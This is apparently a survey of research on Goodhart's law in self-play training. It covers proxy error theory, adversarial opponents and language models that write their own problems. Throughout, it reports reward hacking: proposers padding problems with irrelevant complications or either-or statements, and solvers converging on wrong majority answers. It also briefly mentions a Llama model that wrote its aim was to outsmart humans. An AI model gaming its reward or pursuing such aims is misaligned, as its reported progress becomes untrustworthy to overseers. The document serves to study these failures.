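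The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly chosen goals and proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, and if that limit is too low, it may give no protection.

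This account can describe a one-shot game such as rock-paper-scissors as long as the opponent stays the same. Each opponent then gives a proxy with a fixed direction, and the goal is the average result against later opponents. When the opponent is a copy of the policy, the proxy's direction changes after every update. In the disc game, where self-play goes round in a circle, each step gains almost as much as possible for the distance it covers, so the stopping rule would not trigger unless θ were close to 90 degrees, even though version 47 loses to version 0 by the largest possible margin.

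A further problem is that the worst-case goal has no single direction, because the most damaging opponent depends on the current policy. In longer games, a new opponent also leads to different situations, so the same policy no longer corresponds to the same point. Karwowski and colleagues study two reward functions in one environment, whereas self-play typically has one reward function and an environment that changes with the opponent.

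### Errors with heavy tails

The other main account concerns how large a proxy's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study language models that learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains for a high score from the reward model. A penalty usually keeps it close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues write the score as

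U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

A penalty for diverging from the original model can fail when the reward model's error has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that the reward model overrates by 100,000 points. A new policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, scores about 100 points higher on average. Its KL divergence from the original model, the usual penalty, is only about 0.006, and 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small divergence and no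 gain in true value. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, however, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests two open reward models and finds scores mostly consistent with light tails. It also notes that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Game results are bounded between −1 and +1, so heavy tails cannot explain the failures of self-play. The error can still span the whole scale, since a policy can score +1 against its training opponent and −1 against another.

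The assumption of independence is more relevant to self-play. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only at middling levels. Selecting the highest scores then picks out middling cases with huge positive errors, and the expected true value falls to the average. In self-play, the error depends on the policy because training selects whatever scores well against the current opponent, including tricks that work against no other opponent.

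Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their cases, the goal G and the error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. For very high scores m, the expected value of the goal is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, two thirds of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest is error. Among the highest scores, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Pushing up the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

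The goal falls faster in that second case when the error's tail is thinner, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had linked the strong form to errors with thicker tails than the goal. The newer result shows that the connection between error and goal can matter as much as the size of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial players to future work, so neither paper covers an opponent that responds to the policy.

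### Theory for a measure that moves

There is much less theory about measures that change during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which someone repairs the evaluator after each exploit and the policy then adapts to the repair. In self-play, the opponent's updates serve as the repairs, but nobody checks whether they fix the right weakness.

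*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) models how well a system's internal score tracks an external one. If ρ is the alignment between them and θ stands for the system's adjustable parameters, then

dρ/dt ≈ −γ · ‖dθ/dt‖

where γ is a positive constant. Larger updates make the alignment decay faster, so continued improvement requires new human data, stronger teachers or better checks to restore it. The paper presents this equation as a heuristic. It makes the decay depend only on the size of the updates, so it would predict the same loss of alignment in the disc game as in a game where every update brings real progress.

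### An exact referee and a learned one

A reward model can be wrong about the outcome itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a failure to rank outputs in the order developers want. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A policy trained on its scores may write longer answers that are no better.

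Further testing with the same reward model won't reveal that error, because the model will keep giving long answers high scores. Somebody has to read the answers or find another way to check them. In a game, a recorded win over q is a real win, and if the policy has a weakness against s, a computer can play s and record the loss correctly without human judgement, though s may be hard to find.

Only the final result has this advantage. KataGo's network estimated its chances of winning during play, and those estimates were badly wrong in games that the rules then scored correctly. The rules can also differ from what people have in mind, as they did when KataGo lost to the passing trick.

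Developers can also add an ordinary Goodhart problem to self-play by rewarding something other than the result. The first version of Singh's agent received a bonus for locking tiles, and a programming error repeated the bonus for every locked tile at every step. Total rewards in an episode reached plus or minus 10,000, while gaining a tile added 0.1 and winning added nothing. This was one of five faults in the agent, which won only 26.8% of its games against a random player after 84,000 episodes.

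### Can adaptive opponents escape Goodhart's law?

Some people argue that it helps to train against an opponent that also learns. They say Goodhart's law is about static targets. If a policy learns a shortcut that works only against its current opponent, a learning opponent will find the flaw and exploit it. The opponent need not be a perfect measure of anything, as long as it keeps producing cases that the policy can't handle, because the policy then has to learn something more general. Supporters apply the same reasoning to proposals for supervising advanced AI by having two systems debate each other.

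The algebra partly supports this. In a zero-sum game, if q scores within ε of a best response to p, then

u(p, q) − W(p) ≤ ε

so the training score overstates the worst case by at most ε. An opponent that always found the best response would remove the error completely. But the same inequality contains the reply to the argument, because everything depends on how good the opponent is at finding the cases that matter. If it overlooks a weakness, the score does too. The proxy has then moved from the score to the process that chooses the opponents.

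The experiments mostly support the reply. Victims, including KataGo, still lost to new adversaries after training against earlier ones, although attacks on KataGo then took more compute. Adaptive opponents therefore seem to reduce the error without removing it.

Training can fail even with a perfect opponent. Suppose a policy always throws rock and its opponent learns to throw paper. The policy scores −1, which is exactly its worst-case score. If it then switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock and the policy scores −1 again. The score is correct in every round, yet the policy keeps cycling through the same moves. To avoid this, it has to remember earlier opponents or damp its own changes, as fictitious play and the penalty methods do. One side may also become so strong that the other stops learning, a failure called disengagement that researchers had already seen in coevolution.

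The argument also needs the game to be zero-sum, because an adversary may otherwise resort to the self-sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues described.

Recent work has turned ordinary proxy problems into games of this kind. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against an imaginary adversary that chooses the true reward. From all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy in the situations a reference policy visits, the adversary picks the one that is worst for the current policy. In five test environments, this training gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy.

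The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. In other situations, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, so the adversary could make it arbitrarily low. Similarly, self-play results provide no direct evidence about positions that never arise in training.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to reward models, with the policy as the adversary. In each round, the reward model trains on all the human judgements collected so far, and the policy then searches for the reward model's biggest exploit by maximising the predicted reward. Here too, adaptation helps only if the search finds the exploit. Someone must also recognise it as an exploit, whereas in a game the rules determine this automatically.

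### When the score works as the goal

In some closed games, the proxy causes no trouble. An agent trained to maximise its score in the Atari game Breakout learns to play Breakout well. The score isn't a perfect match for what a person might want, because bricks further back are worth more and the agent may go for them first. But the agent can only move a paddle, and it can't get a high score that way without playing skilfully. Closed rules alone don't guarantee this, however. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that got a high score in a racing game without completing the course.

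Chess and Go have an even better measure, because winning is the goal of the game and the rules always determine the winner. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* bases its optimism about self-play in such games on this view, and the equilibrium guarantee supports it if training reaches an equilibrium.

The view is well supported if the goal is to beat ordinary opponents, as AlphaZero and KataGo did, but much weaker if the goal is to withstand any opponent. Even an accurate record of wins covers only the opponents already played.

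*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for a complex goal will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. Less capable agents can still do some good with a simple proxy. The rules of Go, by contrast, fit on a page and define winning completely, so winning under the rules is the same as winning the game, however skilled the agent is.

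## 2024 to 2026: language models that set their own problems

A language model that practises on problems it has written itself has no built-in rules for judging the results, unlike a program that plays Go. Researchers have tried using computer programs, majority votes and the model's own judgement to determine whether a problem makes sense, whether an answer is right, and whether practising on the problem is useful.

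Most of these systems have a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds, which is used as a proxy for how much the solver can learn. The solver earns either a grounded reward, checked against something outside the model, or a self-consistency reward for agreeing with the model's other answers. SPIRAL instead has language models play zero-sum games against themselves.

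### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles, using short Python programs. There were three kinds of problem:

- The solver sees a program and an input, and predicts the output.
- The solver sees a program and an output, and finds an input that produces it.
- The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that fits.

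Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer looks at earlier problems and writes a new program with an input, or new inputs for an existing program.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid only if the program finishes without an error, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output both times. That output becomes part of the problem.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt. Any input that produces the right output counts as correct, and a program must also work on examples the solver has not seen.
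4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. (There are also penalties for wrong and badly formatted responses.)

The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average benchmark scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

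| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Coding version | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |

The gains in maths are more surprising, because the model practised only on code. Six models that other teams had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions and that already scored 37.0 in maths. The two that started from the same coding version as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than its 15.2. But Alibaba's ordinary tuning had brought the general version almost as far in maths as self-play did, so part of the gain may come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

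The proposer's reward accounts for at most a small part of the gain. The general version's overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the proposer's skill follow from that training.

Checking a model's answers also doesn't guarantee that its reasoning is acceptable. A Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying things while working on a problem, including that its aim was to outsmart humans and other machines. It is unclear whether the training caused this.

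### R-Zero: answers settled by a vote

Many problems have no program that can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, on maths questions in ordinary language. It replaced the checking program with a vote among the solver's own answers.

The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

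1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty if other questions in the same batch have similar wording. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. Once the proposer has trained, it writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. It earns 1 each time it gives the majority answer.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but of the solver's ten answers, five are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The proposer gets the full reward, the question passes the filter, and training makes the solver more likely to answer 12.

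The method still worked at first. Over three rounds, the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 42.6 to 49.1. The same model reached 46.4 with Absolute Zero, so the method with no outside check did better here, though it had the advantage of practising maths directly. After a fourth round of the unchecked method, the model's score fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to decline later.

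The training answers became less accurate well before the scores fell. VentureBeat reported that the majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4. The maths score was still rising in the third round, so a solver can evidently benefit for a while from training on answers that are wrong more than a third of the time.

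R-Zero is also not a zero-sum game. If all ten answers agree, the solver earns 1 on average and the proposer 0, for a total of 1. If half agree, the solver earns 0.5 and the proposer 1, for a total of 1.5. In their conference slides for *Position*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call language-model self-play "not real self-play" for this reason, and compare it to a curriculum the model writes for itself. Even if training settled at an equilibrium, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games would not apply.

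### The reward for being hard to solve

A proposer that earns one minus the success rate does best with problems that the solver rarely gets right, as long as it gets them right at least once. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the expected share of failures. The second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail, because the proposer earns nothing for those.

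| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The peak is at about 26%. The formula does not account for why the other attempts fail. A problem might be hard because it needs an idea the solver is close to learning, or because it is long and badly written.

If the solver proves a theorem 90% of the time and the proposer adds six irrelevant complications, each with a 20% chance of making the solver slip, the success rate drops to 0.9 × 0.8⁶, or about 24%. The proposer's expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.65, even though the new problem requires no additional mathematics. Adding complications is much easier than finding a theorem that needs a new idea, so the proposer is likely to learn this trick first.

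R-Zero's formula, which peaks at 50% agreement, has the same weakness. An ambiguous question can easily reach that peak because half the answers may follow one reading and half another. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* had already warned of this problem.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that proposers drifted towards convoluted problems during long training runs. The experiments used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems, most of them adapted from school and university mathematics.

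They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in Lean proofs, and added a third role called the guide. In each round, the proposer looks at every target problem that remains unsolved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both the targets and the new problems eight times each, and Lean checks the proofs. The guide, another copy of the model, scores each new problem for how closely it relates to its target and how clearly it is stated. The proposer earns

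(1 − success rate) × guide's score

It earns nothing for a problem the solver never proves, or for one whose success rate is in the top 30% of the batch.

Without the guide, over 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets'. A statement like "A or B or C" is true if any part is true, so a long one can contain an easy claim among several difficult ones. The solver has to search for the easy part and learns little from finding it. With the guide, the problems stayed about as simple as the targets.

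The version without the guide also gave the solver far more problems it could learn to solve, yet the solver solved fewer targets. Judged by the proposer's own reward, this version would have looked better. This is closer to an extremal Goodhart failure than the defeats in Go were, because the proposer came up with strange problems by pursuing a high score.

Bailey and colleagues compared the methods by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

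R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M marks the midpoint, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling was 7% higher for the full method than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 8 million attempts, the full method had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning never solved.

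The guide explains only part of the improvement. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty, since dropping data points at random moved the ceiling by about 1.1%. Tying each new problem to an unsolved target appears to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both the targets and the guide from the proposer's instructions and reward, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

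They also tried leaving the proposer untrained. This beat reinforcement learning but did worse than training the proposer without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem an unchanging proposer wrote. Training the proposer had added only 1.4 points in Absolute Zero, but it may matter more in a long training run, when the solver has time to master the easy problems.

After 6.3 million attempts, the model with 7 billion parameters had solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. This does not show that the smaller model is better at mathematics, because it had trained on those same problems for about 200 rounds, and a target counted as solved if any of its attempts had succeeded.

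Disengagement, familiar from coevolution, also occurred here. With one popular training algorithm, the solver began giving nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

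### Old questions in new words

A proposer can also meet its target by repeatedly asking the same kind of question. R-Zero's repetition penalty was meant to prevent this, but in *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty kept falling while repetition rose. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each new question was equivalent to one of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

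The penalty compared questions only within a batch, so the proposer could freely repeat an old question in the next round. It also compared only wording, so a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits by their legs counted as different from one about counting vehicles by their wheels, though both need the same equations.

R-Diverse closes the first gap by storing past questions and penalising new ones for their similarity to the closest stored question and their average similarity to the whole collection. It also mixes old questions back into the solver's training, much as AlphaStar's league kept its former players as opponents. To close the second gap, another model translates each question into a Python program with neutral variable names, and the system compares the programs instead of the wording.

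The table shows average maths scores over five rounds.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, fifth round | R-Diverse, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

R-Zero's smaller model lost nearly everything it had gained, while R-Diverse was still improving when the experiment stopped. R-Diverse's smaller model reached 49.6 without the memory of past questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so both parts helped. The proposer still kept the solver near a 50% success rate, and its later questions were harder. The first-round solver got 55% of first-round questions right, but only 41% of fifth-round questions.

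This suggests that repetition caused much of R-Zero's early decline. R-Diverse still takes its answers from a vote, but Li and colleagues ran it for only five rounds, so the result doesn't show that voting is safe over longer runs.

### Measuring what there is to learn

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a direct measure of whether a new batch of problems can teach the model anything. They train a model on the generated text and record its prediction error on each word when it first reaches that word and again after training ends. The total drop in error is their estimate of learnable information.

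If a model gives a word a probability of 1/8 before training and 1/2 after, the surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, and the word contributes 2 bits. A random digit contributes nothing, because its probability is 1/10 both before and after. A word that the model could already predict with certainty also contributes nothing. Unlike a success rate, the measure therefore separates useful difficulty from noise and repetition.

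Liu and colleagues applied this measure to a small reproduction of Absolute Zero's set-up. Learnable information fluctuated sharply over rounds of self-play and did not rise steadily. Problems that required a whole program contained much more of it than the other two kinds. They conclude that better rewards will not be enough to sustain the loop, which also needs a proposer and checker that improve along with the solver, a growing model or computing budget, and information from outside. Their experiments fit this argument but are too small to establish it. They also point out that the measure is new, and that text can contain a lot of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task.

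Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a cheaper measure with a similar name. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts the next round's text:

gain = (average surprise at the new round) − (average surprise at the old round)

A gain near zero means the new text looks much like the old. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. The usual warning signs, such as the variety of the solver's wording and the spread of its rewards, fluctuated but did not predict the decline. Wang and colleagues therefore stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

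The two measures can give different results. If a proposer began to write random text, a model fitted to the previous round would assign it very low probability, and Wang and colleagues' gain would rise. Liu and colleagues' measure would stay low, because no model can learn to predict random text. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right.

### Filtering problems before training

R-Zero uses the same vote to choose which problems enter training and which answers earn a reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the two decisions to find out which one keeps self-play stable.

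Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. A filter, when on, ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. When the filter was off, anything in a readable format was admitted.

The solver's grounded reward was 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. Its self-consistency reward for an answer was the share of 16 answers that agreed with it, so an answer given 12 times earned 0.75 whether or not it was correct. The proposer always earned one minus the solver's success rate, but the researchers measured success against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

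They repeated the experiment on a twin task that uses a miniature language with 15 operations. The base model had never seen this language, and every program in it returns a single whole number, so outputs cannot be ambiguous. The table gives final accuracy on both tasks.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
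| Python's output | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's output | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python's output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(On the twin task, the miniature language's own interpreter takes the place of Python.)

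The filter made far more difference to the Python model than the choice of reward did. The model learned under all three reward schemes with the filter on, including the one in which neither role's reward depended on the true output, but ended below 0.01 under all four with it off.

The twin task shows two separate problems. Solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to where they started on this task, so their collapse in Python must have come from something the miniature language lacks. Pu and colleagues trace it to programs whose printed output depends on chance or on details of how Python displays a number, which makes a reward for matching that output close to noise. Solvers with a self-consistency reward got worse even on the twin task, where every valid program has exactly one answer.

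Those solvers learned to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the gap between their self-consistency reward and their true accuracy reached almost 1, which means they were giving the same wrong answer nearly every time. Samuel had guarded his checkers program against a similar trick. Bad problems earned more reward than good ones, because the solvers agreed most easily on problems with no clear answer, so the reward did not limit the influence of bad problems.

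Counterintuitively, with the filter off and a self-consistency reward for the solver, the Python model collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. The researchers attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could converge more quickly. But the comparison rests on two runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the run that used the true output in the proposer's reward finished ahead, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

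Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky filter, using the self-consistency reward and a proposer judged by its own claims. When the filter let in 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between reward and accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on a separate test of the same skill fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on that test was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

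This collapse did not show in the average over several kinds of test. With the 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its level before training, though a strict filter would have raised it to 0.619. A developer who tracked only the average and compared it only with its starting level would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 under a strict filter, even though a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm.

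The strict filter eventually left the solver with too few new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were both valid and suitably difficult, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored ones. Loosening the filter did not help, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside sources.

### What supplies the outside check

The next table shows what tests the problems and the answers in each of these systems.

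| System | Check on the problem | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python runs it twice | Python |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | A guide compares it with an unsolved target | Lean |
| Survive or Collapse, with filter and self-consistency reward | Python runs it twice | Agreement among 16 answers |
| R-Zero | Between three and seven of ten answers agree | Majority vote |
| R-Diverse | Answers partly agree, and other models look for repeats | Majority vote |

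Python and Lean can check whether an answer is right, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Lean would have accepted correct proofs of the either-or statements indefinitely. In Self-Guided Self-Play, people helped decide which problems were worthwhile by choosing the collection of targets and writing the guide's instructions. During a long trial run, they read the generated problems and noted their faults, then wrote instructions for the guide to mark down problems with those faults. The guide did not learn, and Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a guide that learns.

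The systems that rely on voting have no such source of correction during training, although their models learned from a lot of human text beforehand. R-Zero and the unfiltered self-consistency runs suggest that voting can work for a few rounds, but not reliably for longer. Checking only the problems was enough in Pu and colleagues' experiments, though they used one small model and one kind of skill.

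Most open-ended work has neither kind of check. No program can confirm that a letter is tactful or that career advice is sound. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model self-play, found that most studies are confined to fields such as maths and coding, where answers are easy to verify.

Another model can judge the answers instead, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples chosen because length, formatting or a confident tone might sway the judge towards the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer 54% of the time, or 75% when given a list of explicit criteria. The best judge reached 84% with such a list. Because the examples were chosen to mislead, the error rates are a poor guide to how judges do on ordinary answers. But training against a judge rewards a solver for finding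 answers that mislead the judge.

### G-Zero: doing without a check

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to avoid checkers, votes and judges altogether. The proposer writes a request together with a short hint, such as a request for a speech and advice on how to structure it. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint:

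δ = average over the answer's words of [log P(word without hint) − log P(word with hint)]

If the hint cuts the probability of a typical word from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is about 0.22. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. δ is meant to be large only if the hint supplied something the solver was missing.

The solver then answers each request again with the hint, and trains to prefer the second answer to the first. The researchers keep only the half of the requests with the lowest δ, because a hint that changes the answer a lot may have given the answer away. In the data they kept, δ averaged about 0.05, so a typical hint made the words of the original answer about 5% less likely.

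The weakness of δ is that it measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the hint improves it. A misleading hint can change an answer as much as a good one. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method approaches the best possible policy, but the proof assumes that the requests cover a wide enough range and that the hinted answers are nearly always better. An outside check would be needed to establish the second assumption.

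They trained two models for two rounds and averaged seven scores, four of which measure how precisely a model follows instructions.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero, round 1 | G-Zero, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.95 | 32.59 | 34.96 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.77 | 40.89 | 43.08 | 43.90 |

G-Zero's gains were small but consistent, whereas R-Zero improved Qwen's maths but made it worse at conversation and at following instructions. G-Zero also raised Qwen's score on a hard maths competition from 7.2% to 12.4%, even though more than 70% of its training requests were for advice, writing and other work with no checkable answer. Its results for conversation, scored by a judge model, were mixed. Llama's score rose from 24.1 to 27.9, while Qwen's fell from 8.9 to 8.5.

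R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also improved in its first two rounds and did not visibly decline until the fourth. Two rounds of G-Zero are therefore too few to tell whether it avoids the same decline. A decline in a longer run would also be harder to notice, because most of these requests have no right answer to compare with.

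## 2017 to 2026: the dispute over self-play as a route to general capability

A language model that writes its own problems needs some outside check on its answers. The rules of a zero-sum game provide one, but winning may not require any ability that is useful outside the game. Some researchers have nevertheless expected self-play to lead to general intelligence. Since 2019, several groups have tested whether agents trained on games get better at anything else.

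### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, made the best-known case for self-play as a route to general capability. *An observation on self-play*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes part of his email on the subject, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever reasoned that agents placed together always challenge each other at the right level of difficulty, as children do and as superintelligences of similar ability would. He argued that because an agent can get ahead only by outsmarting the rest, agents are rewarded for becoming more intelligent "without bound". In his view, self-play gets "something out of nothing" because the best strategy can be immensely complex even when the rules are simple.

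In a 2017 talk, which *An observation on self-play* also describes, Sutskever applied the idea to human evolution. He argued that once early humans lived in groups, their standing depended on competing with others about as clever as themselves. The threat was "less the lion and more the other humans", so a little more intelligence always helped. Sutskever admitted that the scientific support was thin, joking that at least one paper backed it up.

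The argument has four steps:

1. A copy of the agent is always a well-matched opponent.
2. Every gain makes the opponent stronger too, so there is always more to learn.
3. What the agent learns is intelligence, and not just skill at this game.
4. The agent can use that intelligence on tasks outside the game.

The first step holds for any symmetric game. The second fails in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw, and in the disc game, where the versions cycle even though each beats the last. The second step can hold for a long time in a deep game like Go, as AlphaZero showed, even if Go requires no general skill.

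The last two steps need the game to demand general skills, and complexity alone doesn't guarantee that. The best strategy for Go is very complex, but it consists entirely of knowledge about Go. Early humans competed through language, alliances and tools, so almost any useful ability could raise someone's standing. The evolutionary example therefore supports self-play in a world about as varied as ours, which is much more varied than a game with simple rules.

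### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained OpenAI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each team had one to three members, and the play area contained walls, ramps and boxes that agents could move or lock in place. At each moment, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise. Seekers earned the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

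After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After about 100 million, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders soon learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. By 380 million games, seekers had found that a quirk of the simulation let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. Hiders then began locking every box before they built anything.

To test whether these skills helped on other tasks, the researchers reset the last layers of the trained network and trained it on five new ones. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one first trained to explore, using rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

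| Task | Effect of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than exploring first |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

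The last row is the most surprising, since the agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks could reuse what they had learned about perceiving a scene, but that their skills were too entangled to apply separately to another task. The tasks were also about as close to the original game as they could be, with the same objects and controls.

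The experiment also gives little support to the idea of unlimited improvement. Baker and colleagues say the possible strategies in this environment are inherently bounded and that agents would probably not get past the sixth stage.

### XLand

If a single game teaches skills that are too specific, one response is to train on many games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind did this in a simulated world called XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combined a landscape, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals combined simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide-and-seek, one player had to see the other, who had to avoid being seen. Some games were fully competitive, some were fully cooperative and many were in between.

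The agent saw its own goal but not those of the other players. It trained on 700,000 games, and the training system kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agent's current performance. Each generation of agents learned from the one before and joined the pool of players that later agents met.

The final agent earned some reward in every held-out task that a person could solve. It did well at capture the flag, which it had never played. Another 100 million steps of training on a new task, which took about half an hour, often improved its performance greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

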